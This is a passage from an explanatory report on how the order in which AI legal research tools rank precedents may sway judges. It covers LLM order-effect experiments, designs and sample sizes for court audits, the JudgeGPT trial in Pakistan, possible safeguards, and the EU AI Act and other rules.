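All three gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.2, the newer model. Asking for an extra rating halfway through increased the difference to 1.80 points for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-5.2. The extra rating also raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both orders, which Bessis and colleagues did not see in people. A tool that scores a case in stages could therefore give a different result from one that reads everything before scoring.

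Bessis and colleagues then tried telling the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their rating. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth of its average size. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled the effect. None of the three instructions removed the effect from either model.

The researchers didn't ask for verdicts, so we can't tell whether the order of the evidence would have changed a conviction. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. The improvement since GPT-4o is a reason to test each new model instead of relying on results from an old one.

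### Changing the outcomes of past cases

The experiment on approval decisions described earlier did give models past cases, but they came from customer service and tax relief, not courts. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 65 borderline requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. In one, a customer asked for a refund on a computer game after three hours of play, when the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours.

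The researchers gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each new request along with three past cases that were almost identical to the request. They changed either the facts of those cases or their recorded decisions. The table shows how often the model approved the new request.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
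| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by about 42 percentage points on average. But when the model saw no recorded decisions, past cases whose facts justified approval lowered approvals by 26 points compared with cases whose facts justified denial. One explanation is a contrast effect, in which a request with three hours of play looks worse next to past requests with less than two hours. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points.

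In a real database, facts and outcomes usually go together. The approval rates are 44.1% with past cases that the company rightly approved and 28.7% with cases that it rightly denied, a difference of only 15 points. A list of tenants' wins might similarly push a model towards the tenant much less than the 42-point figure suggests.

Past approvals could even push a model towards denial. Real precedents are rarely near-copies of the dispute, so Yao and colleagues also showed the model past cases written for a different request under the same policy. The effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points, with a margin of error that reached zero, while the effect of the facts was still 22 points. If the two effects add up, as they nearly did with the near-copies, a list of approved cases would make approval about 13 points less likely than a list of denied ones. An auditor therefore can't assume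 that a model will lean towards the side that won more of the listed cases.

Yao and colleagues compared cases with different content, not the same cases in different orders, so their results are evidence that the selection of cases affects language models. An auditor could extend the experiment to test order by using the same two cases each time, one approved and one denied, and swapping their positions.

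### From a skewed list to a judge's decision

An output audit can show that a list could influence a judge, but not that it did. The exposure calculation depends on how judges read. If a judge reads all ten cases with equal care, every position has equal exposure, and the tenant's share in the earlier example falls from 82% to 50%. If the judge opens only the top case, even a list that alternates between the sides gives one of them 100% of the exposure. The judge may also find the missing cases in the lawyers' briefs, or reject the model's summary after reading the decisions it cites.

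## How can a court measure the effect on its judges?

An effect audit tests whether what a tool shows changes what judges read, cite or decide. To attribute a difference in decisions to the tool, the auditor has to compare groups of judges or disputes that are otherwise alike, and random assignment is the most reliable way to create them. A court can randomise the order of a practice list, the order of a few results in its working tool, or which judges get the tool. If it can't randomise anything, it can compare decisions before and after the vendor changes the ranking.

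| Design | What differs between the groups | What a gap in decisions measures |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Order of a fixed set of cases | Order effect in practice disputes |
| Shuffle in a live tool | Order of cases with nearly equal scores | Order effect of modest changes in rank, in real disputes |
| Random access | Whether the judge has the tool | Combined effect of everything the tool does |
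| Comparison around an update | Old ranking or new ranking | Effect of the whole update, if nothing else changed |

The laboratory study gives the clearest answer about order, because every judge receives the same cases. It can also measure accuracy if the practice disputes have answers that experts can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing requests to rule against a defendant who never responded. Reviewers with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average legal requirement than those without it. On requirements that called for a long search through documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. This experiment varied access to the assistant, but a court could use a similar set-up to give everyone the same precedents in different orders. Judges in a laboratory study may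 not read as they would at work. They may be less careful because nobody loses money or appeals the ruling, or more careful because researchers are watching.

Giving randomly chosen judges access to the tool tests it in real courts, but can't isolate the effect of order. If judges with the tool rule for tenants more often, the cause could be the precedents it selects, their order, the written summary or a draft ruling.

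An auditor can measure the effect without altering the tool by studying rulings before and after the vendor updates it. The auditor compares the change in rulings at courts that use the updated tool with the change at courts that use another one. Srinivasan made the same kind of comparison between judges who had just sentenced a murderer and judges who hadn't. If the update changes which cases the tool lists as well as their order, the result will combine the effects of both changes. The auditor also needs lists saved before the update, and if the vendor adjusts its ranking a little every week, there is no clear date to separate before from after.

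### A shuffle inside a working tool

Of the four designs, only the live shuffle isolates an order effect in real disputes. Search engineers have used a similar method. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes FairPairs, a test that groups neighbouring search results into pairs and randomly picks which of the two goes first. The researchers ran it without users' knowledge for about three months on a search engine for some 350,000 academic articles, and recorded 48,976 clicks from 44,399 queries.

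The researchers also moved the fiftieth result into the top eight to check whether people would click on it less. A court couldn't justify doing the same with precedents in a litigant's case, so it would have to shuffle only precedents that equally merit the higher place.

Suppose the tool scores each case from 0 to 1 for relevance to the mould dispute. The binding 1974 decision stays at the top. Below it are four persuasive cases, two for each side, with scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, and then a case with a score of 0.70. The tool puts the four close cases in random order and leaves the rest in place. It never adds or removes a case, or moves a persuasive case above a binding one.

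The court has to decide how close two cases' scores must be to treat the cases as equally relevant. It could show legal experts pairs of cases with different gaps in score, without revealing the scores, and ask which case is more relevant. If the experts choose the higher-scored case only about half the time when the gap is 0.02, the tool's ordering of cases with that gap carries almost no information about relevance. The auditor should measure each gap from the highest score in the group, because otherwise a chain of small gaps could put a very relevant case and a weak one in the same group.

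The tool should randomly choose the order once for each dispute and keep it for every query. The Chinese legal searchers entered nearly seven queries per task, so choosing again for each query would show many judges both orders. If the tool also writes a summary, the language model's input should not follow the shuffled order. Otherwise the shuffle could change both the list and the summary, and the auditor couldn't tell which change affected the judges.

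For each dispute, the audit needs a log of:

- the cases shown, with their ranks and scores and the version of the tool
- the cases that the judge or a clerk opened
- how long each case stayed on screen while the reader was active
- the cases that the ruling cites, which the auditor adds later

The auditor also records which cases the parties had cited before the search. A judge will probably read those cases wherever they rank, so the shuffle should matter less for them.

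The main outcome is who won. The auditor compares how often tenants win when the first of the close cases favors the tenant with how often they win when it favors the landlord. Which cases judges read and cite, and the size of any award, are secondary outcomes. Legal experts decide which side each case favors without seeing the order. If three of the close cases favor the tenant and one favors the landlord, a random order will put a case favoring the tenant first 75% of the time, so the auditor should compare disputes with the same split or weight the results to correct for differences in the split.

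Before the first shuffle, the auditor publishes a plan that sets the maximum gap in score, the main outcome, the statistical test, the number of disputes and the end date. The plan should keep every shuffled dispute in the analysis, including those where nobody opened a case. Whether anyone opens a case depends on its rank, so dropping those disputes would make the two groups no longer comparable. The plan should also cover disputes that settle before a ruling, and name any subgroups, such as tenants without lawyers. Without these commitments, an auditor with five outcomes and ten subgroups could almost always find some effect to report.

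### When rank can stand in for reading

The shuffle can also help answer a harder question, which is how much reading a case changes a ruling. Comparing judges who opened the case with judges who didn't would be misleading, since a judge who already favors the tenant may look for cases that support the tenant. But the shuffle changes at random who opens the case. Economists call such a source of random variation an instrument, and use it like this:

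effect of reading = effect of rank on the outcome / effect of rank on reading

If a higher rank makes judges 30 percentage points more likely to read the tenant's case and makes tenants 3 points more likely to win, the estimated effect of reading is 0.03 / 0.30, or 10 points. This estimate applies only to judges who read the case when it is near the top and skip it when it is lower, not to those who read everything. It also assumes that no judges read the case only when it is lower.

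Economists have measured how order affects their own reading. The National Bureau of Economic Research announces new papers in a weekly email, and their order was effectively random during the period that Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015) studied in *It's Good to be First*. They conclude that list placement can influence even expert searchers. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, being listed first gave a paper 33% more views, 29% more downloads and 27% more citations. Citations rose almost as much as downloads, as we would expect if the extra readers cited the paper about as often as others did. Further down the list, though, views and downloads kept falling while citations did not, so extra reading doesn't always lead to extra citations. In the published version, Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy readers skim the first few papers on the list.

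Rank works as an instrument for reading only if it affects the ruling solely through whether the judge reads the case. This assumption fails if judges take a high rank as a sign of authority. Suppose 60% of judges read the tenant's case wherever it is, and another 30% read it only when it is near the top. Reading it raises the tenant's chance of winning by 10 points, so the second group adds 3 points to the overall effect of rank. But judges in the first group trust the case more when it is near the top, which raises the tenant's chance by 2 points among them and adds 1.2 points to the overall effect. Dividing the total of 4.2 points by 0.30, the share of judges who read the case only because of its rank, gives an estimate of 14 points for the effect of reading, when the true effect is 10.

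Judges have good reason to trust the ranking, because a search tool is supposed to put the best cases first. An auditor could test whether this trust contributes to the effect by telling a random half of the judges that close cases appear in random order. If the estimated effect of order is 14 points among judges who weren't told and 10 among those who were, trust in the ranking probably explains the 4-point difference.

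A shuffle creates another problem, because moving the tenant's case up moves another case down. If the other case favors the landlord, tenants may win more often partly because fewer judges read it, but the formula would count the whole change as an effect of the tenant's case. Neither problem affects the simple comparison of win rates, which measures the total effect of order and is enough for a court that only wants to know whether order matters.

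### How many decisions an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss a real effect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. The number of decisions needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tenants who win in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When both shares are near 50%, the numerator is about 3.92. To detect a 5-percentage-point effect, the audit needs 3.92 / 0.05², or about 1,570 decisions per group.

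The effect may well be smaller. If a higher rank makes judges 30 percentage points more likely to read the tenant's case, and reading it changes outcomes by 10 points, then rank changes outcomes by 3 points, and the audit needs about 4,360 decisions per group. This estimate counts only the effect of the tenant's case. If the landlord's case loses as many readers as the tenant's gains, the effect could reach 6 points, and about 1,090 decisions per group would be enough.

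But a 30-point change in reading requires a large change in rank. With the illustrative exposures used earlier, if half of the judges who notice a case open it, moving it from second place to first raises reading from 35% to 45%. Swapping the top two cases would then change outcomes by about 2 points, one from each case, and the audit would need about 9,800 decisions per group. A stricter limit on the gap in scores makes the shuffle easier to defend but produces smaller changes in rank, whose effects are harder to detect. Since *Man and machine* found at most modest effects from risk scores, planning for a large effect here would be unwise.

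The effect on what judges read is much easier to measure than the effect on their rulings. If a higher rank raises the share of judges who open a case from 35% to 65%, a court needs about 40 disputes per group to detect the difference. It could learn fairly quickly whether its judges stop near the top of the list, even if it never collects enough rulings to study outcomes.

Randomising whole judges requires more decisions, because one judge's rulings tend to resemble each other. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, studied 112,312 civil lawsuits in US district courts, where cases go to judges at random. Judges' biographies helped predict their decisions, and so did the cases they had cited early in their careers. Twenty rulings by one judge therefore contain less information than 20 rulings by 20 judges. The adjustment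 is

multiplier = 1 + (decisions per judge − 1) × intra-judge correlation

The intra-judge correlation is 0 if a judge's rulings are no more alike than those of different judges, and 1 if each judge always rules the same way. If judges rule for tenants 50% of the time on average, a correlation of 0.05 means that a judge's rate typically differs from that average by about 11 percentage points. With 20 decisions per judge, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

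| Effect on outcomes | Decisions per group, randomising disputes | Decisions per group, randomising judges | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 3,060 | 153 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 8,500 | 425 |

Detecting the 3-point effect by randomising judges would take about 850 judges. That is nearly half of the 1,738 active US federal judges, including bankruptcy and magistrate judges, from whom Jaitley and colleagues drew their sample. The live shuffle largely avoids the multiplier because each judge decides disputes in both groups. A comparison around an update needs more data than a shuffle because it subtracts one change from another. Even without the multiplier, detecting a 5-point effect this way would take about 3,140 decisions in each of four groups, or 12,560 in total.

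The pilot in Los Angeles involves half a dozen judges. If each judge decided 20 suitable disputes with the precedents shown in random order, the audit could reliably detect only an effect of about 26 percentage points or more. To detect smaller effects, courts that use the same tool would have to pool their data.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

A very large trial of an AI tool for judges has already used random access. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges based on OpenAI's now-dated GPT-4 models. They enrolled 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges, in three arms:

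- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 judges got the general course without JudgeGPT

JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation. It turns the judge's question into search terms, ranks passages from 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes by word matching, and gives the ten highest-ranked passages to the language model. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages.

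Targeted training greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Judges assigned to the targeted lectures logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had the tool but only the general course. On average, judges asked a general legal question in about 40% of their conversations and requested specific authorities, such as precedents, in 12%. In 18%, they mainly wanted the tool to choose an outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling.

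The main result is that in a district where 20% of judges had received the tool and targeted training in March 2024, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases that year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. A language model also compared rulings that the same judge had written before and after training. Its ratings suggest a small improvement in quality among judges with the tool and targeted training, though this could be due to chance.

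According to the registered design, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the first 979 judges to sign up for the trial all went into the largest of its three arms, and the researchers randomised only whether they got the tool early or late. Only the 580 judges who signed up later could be assigned to any of the three arms. These later judges were less confident in their legal research, rating it about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the earlier ones.

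In the full sample, the tool and targeted training raised the share of judges who said they often used generative AI by 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues included only the trained judges from the second lottery, the increase was 8 points and could have been due to chance. Many judges in the control group also used AI, and 55% of them said they did so often. Mehmood says in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) that some judges were already using commercial chatbots, which frequently invented Pakistani case law.

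The estimate for resolved cases is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of randomised judges. Court records only gave totals by district, so the researchers compared districts with more trained judges to districts with fewer. But the share of trained judges also depends on how many volunteered, and districts with more volunteers may have been speeding up anyway. The comparison has only one year of data after the training began, and in that year the number of cases closed nationwide rose by 50%. The method removes any increase that all districts shared, but differences in growth between districts could still be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

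The size of the effect is also hard to believe. By the researchers' calculation, each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, an increase of a third. Active users sent an average of about 44 prompts a month in 2024, so this would mean almost one extra resolved case per prompt. One summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the share of judges trained in a district, although a share can't be greater than 1. Some increase in speed is plausible, but a court shouldn't plan on one this large.

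### Precedents in the JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood and colleagues counted references to statutes and precedents in the judges' rulings. Judges who used the tool after targeted training made an estimated 2.9 fewer references per ruling than the control group, which averaged 7.4. The true change could be anywhere from about 9 fewer to 3 more. A joint test of both groups with the tool gives p = 0.037, which is weak evidence of some change. However, an appendix table puts the average for what appears to be the same measure at about 125 instead of about 7, which casts doubt on the counts.

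Even a reliable count wouldn't show which precedents the judges cited or whether JudgeGPT had found them. The researchers did not randomise which passages the tool retrieved or the order in which it presented them. They classified the conversations using only the judges' prompts, not the tool's answers, and did not test whether access to the tool changed which side won. The trial therefore provides evidence about the effect of having an AI assistant, but not about the effect of which precedents it selects or how it orders them.

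If JudgeGPT had shuffled the ten passages before giving them to the language model in a random half of disputes, the researchers could have tested whether the order changed the answers and then the rulings. Users sent about 378,000 prompts between March 2024 and May 2026. The two smaller arms also had enough judges for a useful test of access. With 20 comparable decisions from each of the 180 judges per arm, and the same correlation as before, the trial could have detected a difference of about 5 percentage points in win rates. But the researchers collected roughly 4,000 rulings in total, fewer than three per judge.

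### Randomising in a working court

A tenant who loses after a random draw put a precedent favoring the landlord first may feel that a coin toss decided the dispute. Mehmood and colleagues defend their trial partly on the ground of equipoise, meaning nobody knew whether the tool would help or harm. Random ordering meets the same standard if experts can't tell which of two close cases belongs first. It also gives both sides the same chance of the better position, whereas a fixed but arbitrary rule might put one side lower in every dispute. VoxEU's *Order effects reading and citing academic papers*, by the researchers who studied the economics emails, lists random order among the simple remedies for such effects.

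Consent is harder because a trial affects litigants as well as judges. In Pakistan, the judges gave informed consent and two ethics boards approved the trial. The researchers treated worse or more biased rulings as a risk to litigants and looked for signs of them in the data, but such checks find harm only after it has happened. A court could publish a notice and let any party ask for the tool's normal order. If parties have to ask before cases are randomly assigned, the remaining cases are still comparable. The court could also begin with disputes over modest sums and exclude cases that could lead to prison.

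Unlike the users in the FairPairs test, judges should know that an audit is running, but they needn't know which lists it affects. Knowing about the audit may lead them to read further down every list, in which case the audit would understate how much the order usually influences them.

The log is sensitive because it records part of a judge's private deliberation. A losing party would want to know that the judge had the key precedent open for only 20 seconds, and a court president could use reading times to rank judges. Mehmood and colleagues name punitive monitoring as a foreseeable misuse of research like theirs. To reduce these risks, the court could keep the full log itself, replace names with codes and give the analysts only the group, the reading data and the outcome of each dispute. Codes don't hide judges' identities well when only six take part, which is another reason to pool courts.

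The court also needs the vendor's help, or at least permission to reorder the results before the judge sees them. The JudgeGPT researchers didn't need a vendor because they built their own tool. A commercial vendor may not want outsiders to see its scores. It would also benefit from a finding of no effect, so somebody else should control the draw and the analysis. If the vendor updates the ranking during the audit, the analysts should compare only disputes that used the same version.

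Mart found that rankings already change over time and differ widely between databases, so litigants don't get a stable ranking even if a court refuses to run an audit. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that courts' use of AI mostly goes unnoticed. Nobody therefore measures the effects of these changes in ranking, and shuffling close cases for an audit would add little to them.

The fact that vendors already change their rankings only partly justifies a court in randomizing them. A vendor usually changes a ranking to try to improve it, while a court randomizes it to learn something and is responsible for the result. The existing variation can justify shuffling cases with equal claims to a place, but not hiding a binding decision to see whether the judge notices it is missing. A court that wants to test that should use a laboratory study, where the outcome doesn't affect real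 litigants.

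## What can courts change, and what do the rules require?

A court can change how its judges search, or how a tool displays its results, without first measuring the effect on rulings, which could take thousands of decisions. Most of the evidence for such changes involves people other than judges, or tasks other than searching for precedents. Each change has a drawback, and several don't address cases that the tool left out.

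### Changing how judges search

Before opening the tool, a judge could write down a provisional view of the mould dispute, with reasons. If the ruling later differs, the judge can ask which precedent changed the outcome and whether it should have. This takes only a few minutes, but the judge may become attached to the first view. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by Liu and Li of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome first and then asked a language model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the decision, so the judges could easily overlook errors in those arguments. A judge who has written "the tenant should win" might likewise search only for cases that tenants won.

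That study observed judges at work and didn't test the effect of writing down a view. In the experiments on criminal evidence, Wojciechowski and colleagues found that giving an early rating made participants respond more strongly to the evidence that followed, rather than entrenching their first view. Engel and colleagues found no such effect. So it isn't clear whether writing down a first view would make judges too resistant to the precedents or too responsive to them. A judge might reduce both risks by writing down the legal question and what kind of case would settle it, instead of who should win, but this approach would need its own test.

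After reading the list, the judge could also write the best argument for the side they are inclined to rule against. If anchoring works through selective accessibility, this should help, because it brings to mind facts that the first number made the judge less likely to consider. In a study published in 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that an anchor had less influence on German car experts' estimates of a car's value when the experts first had to think of reasons against the anchor. The experts were working in their own field, but they were estimating a price, whereas a judge must decide which side wins.

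It would be quicker to have a language model write the strongest arguments for both sides, as Waldon and colleagues suggest. Nielsen and colleagues warn that this could still anchor the judge. The model would also choose which precedents to mention and which side to present first, so the original problem would remain.

A search in a second database can reveal a precedent that the tool left out, which neither exercise can do. Mart's figures imply that a second search would add about seven new cases to a top ten, and that about four of them would be worth reading if her 2013 example is typical. The court would have to pay for another subscription and the judge would have to look through about seven more judgments for each question, so a court might reserve second searches for close disputes. Mart compared only lists of cases, so we don't know how often the extra cases would change a decision.

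### Changing the list

A tool could show the strongest authority for the tenant next to the strongest authority for the landlord. In the experiments on the British election, alternating the two sides' results removed the ranking's effect on voters. But the law students in Maegherman and colleagues' study still gave more weight to the last piece of evidence when the two sides were mixed, so a judge may be influenced by whichever case they read last.

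The larger problem with showing one case for each side is false balance. If tenants won 14 of the 15 relevant cases, this display makes the law look evenly divided. The tool could correct this impression by showing how many cases each side won and marking which ones are binding. It would still have to choose the "strongest" case for each side, and a poor choice could hurt one party more than a low rank in a longer list would.

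Grouping the results by outcome would avoid reducing each side to one case. In the earlier list with the tenant's five cases on top, only 20% of judges reached the landlord's first case. Under separate headings, that case would be at the top of its own group. Somebody would have to decide who won each case, which is hard when a tenant won on the repairs and lost on the rent. Separate headings may also encourage judges to count cases instead of comparing them.

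Grouping precedents by issue could show the judge that the mould dispute raises separate questions about eviction and repairs. Mock jurors did worse with evidence grouped by issue than with evidence in chronological order, but that result may not apply to precedents, which don't form a single story.

The live shuffle described earlier could also become permanent. Suppose tenants win 52% of close disputes when their precedent comes first and 48% when the landlord's does. If the tool always puts the landlord's case first, tenants win 480 of 1,000 disputes, compared with about 500 if the order is random. The shuffle gives both sides the same chance, but the order would still determine the winner in at least 4% of disputes, and two tenants with the same facts could get different rulings. The FairPairs test used shuffling to learn which results users preferred, not to protect anyone from bias.

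### Showing why a case ranks first

Judges can better decide how much to discount a case's high rank if they know the reason for it. A label might state that a case is first because it binds the court, because 200 later judgments cite it, or because it shares many words with the query.

*What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool for UK judges. As a judge writes, the tool searches about 4,000 past judgments and shows several ranked sentences from them, with citations. It never writes text of its own. Its designers chose to show several examples so that judges would compare them instead of anchoring on one suggestion.

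The designers built four versions of the tool and graded ten suggestions for each of eight test passages, with corrections from a legal expert. Suggestions with similarity scores of 0.85 or higher often repeated the test passage almost word for word. They ranked high because of their wording, not because another court had faced a similar problem. Several of these matches might quote the same famous passage, and a judge could mistake them for independent agreement among many courts. *What the Scores Miss* recommends that tools identify near-copies and tell users when a result ranks high because it shares words with the query.

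The evidence so far covers the tool's search results but not their effect on judges. The designers have planned a study in which UK judges and law clerks would draft text with and without the tool. It would also test whether they can tell near-copies from real analogies. Until then, the best evidence on explanations comes from the British election experiments, where a detailed warning reduced the effect of the biased ranking but didn't remove it. An explanation could also do harm by making a judge trust a poor ranking more.

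Nielsen and colleagues propose showing several AI answers side by side and highlighting the citations that differ. They demonstrate part of this idea with ChainForge, an open-source program that can ask several language models the same question many times. ChainForge saves the questions and answers in a timestamped file.

Nielsen and colleagues use the example of a 2024 insurance case in which Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Google had replaced one of the chatbots, Bard, with Gemini three months before the court published its decision. The researchers repeated the questions and found that even the direction of the answers changed as Google updated its models. The chatbots' answers didn't determine who won the case, but a judge who had seen many answers together might have noticed how unstable they were.

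Such a display of precedents would show the judge when a case at the top of one answer was missing from another. It would take longer to read, and agreement among the answers would not prove that they were complete, since every run could miss the same case. The trampoline example is a demonstration and did not test whether judges decide differently when they see several answers.

### Lawyers and colleagues as a safeguard

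In an adversarial system, judges also learn about precedents from the lawyers on each side. If the tool leaves out the landlord's best precedent, the landlord's lawyer has a strong incentive to supply it. The American Bar Association's model rules also require lawyers to tell the court about directly adverse binding authority that the other side hasn't mentioned. That duty would cover the 1974 decision, but not the persuasive cases that matter most when no binding decision exists.

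The safeguard is weaker if everyone uses the same tool. Suppose the judge and the two lawyers each have a 30% chance of missing a certain case. If their searches are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they ask the same tool similar questions, the chance that all three miss it could be as high as 30%. A court that wants to rely on lawyers to find cases it misses therefore has some reason to use a different search tool from theirs.

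Many tenants have no lawyer. If only the landlord has one, that lawyer will supply the missing cases that help the landlord, which could make a balanced list one-sided. The judge could send both parties any important cases that neither cited and invite a reply before ruling. This would delay the decision, and a tenant without legal training may not know how to argue that a precedent doesn't apply to their case.

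Appeal judges also have colleagues who can correct them. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. The judges valued discussing cases with one another. The Supreme Court typically sits in panels of five. In the earlier example, each judge had an 18% chance of opening the binding decision when it was listed sixth. If five judges search independently, the chance that at least one opens it is 63%, but if one assistant searches for the whole panel, the chance stays at 18%.

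One judge said that an assistant may research and analyse the cases, "but I will then go to the cases". Reading the cases can expose a wrong summary, but it may not reveal a case the assistant left out. Trial judges usually sit alone and have less time per case, so they may need the other safeguards more.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that helps a court research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a specific dispute. The Act's explanation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as Recital 61, mentions the risks of bias, error and opacity.

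A tool that ranks precedents could count as high-risk or not, depending on what it does. In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission treats a tool as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, identifies relevant precedents and suggests how they apply. A tool that searches by keyword or general area of law is only a search engine, so it is not high-risk. The Commission also exempts a public database of case law with natural-language search and summaries of the results, because it considers these narrow procedural tasks.

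The judge's question about mould fits both descriptions, because it is a natural-language search that also contains facts the tool uses to select cases. If the judge pasted in the whole file and the tool explained how each precedent applied, the high-risk label would clearly fit better. But the order of the cases could influence the judge just as much after a simple search. A vendor can't necessarily avoid the high-risk label by putting search and drafting in separate modules, since the Commission assesses the system as a whole when its combined output may influence the decision.

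These distinctions could change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines will still influence regulators.

For a high-risk tool, the European Commission's *Article 26* would require a court to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the court controls them. The article doesn't specify that the logs must include the cases shown or their order. The court would also have to inform natural persons when it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. It would therefore have to inform the tenant but not a landlord that is a company, and it wouldn't have to show either of them the list of cases.

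The Act deals with influence on judges mainly through *Article 14*, on human oversight. The vendor must supply the tool in a way that enables users to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Users must also be able to disregard that output. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether the tool changes judges' decisions.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on vendors and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also consider the duty hard to enforce. For example, a vendor could display a warning above every list, but a judge with 40 motions to decide that day might still read only the first two cases.

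None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for AI that assists courts. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A court that installs a tool today could therefore have until August 2030, unless the vendor redesigns it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates are fixed.

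Vendors also lack most of the technical standards they could follow to show compliance. Only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

### Guidance outside the EU

Brazil's national rules classify some court uses of AI as high-risk and attach safeguards to them. American courts have no equivalent law, and Ferrari and colleagues describe the US system as shaped more by local experiments than by orders from above. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 permits AI, warns against delegating decisions to it, recommends that users verify its output and encourages courts to consider disclosing their use of AI. The guidance is advisory, so it doesn't require courts to log rankings, tell the parties about a search or test how a tool affects judges.

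California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, required them to adopt a policy on generative AI before using it. According to CalMatters, the policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who finds every precedent with AI but writes part of the ruling doesn't have to disclose it. Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about tests of the Learned Hand tool on their cases. The state rule requires court policies to address matters such as confidentiality, accuracy and discrimination, but not effects on judges or logs of how AI tools rank precedents.

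Even a broader duty to disclose might achieve little without a way to check compliance. Nielsen and colleagues found no disclosures in 20 recent filings to California judges who require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Perhaps none of those lawyers had used AI, but the researchers suspect that some use goes unreported.

The UK judiciary's guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name, a principle the judges in the focus groups also emphasised. Under the 2025 version, judges generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment, so the guidance gives the parties no general right to learn which tool the judge used or the order in which it presented the cases.

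UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025. They recommend transparency, human oversight and systems that outsiders can audit. But the guidelines are voluntary, so they don't require logs, disclosure or tests either.

In its contract with a vendor, a court can require more than these rules do. The most useful term would require the tool to save each query, the software version and the full list of cases in the order shown. Without that list, an auditor who later suspects a problem can't reconstruct what the judge saw. Such a log takes little storage, but it needs the same protection as an audit log.
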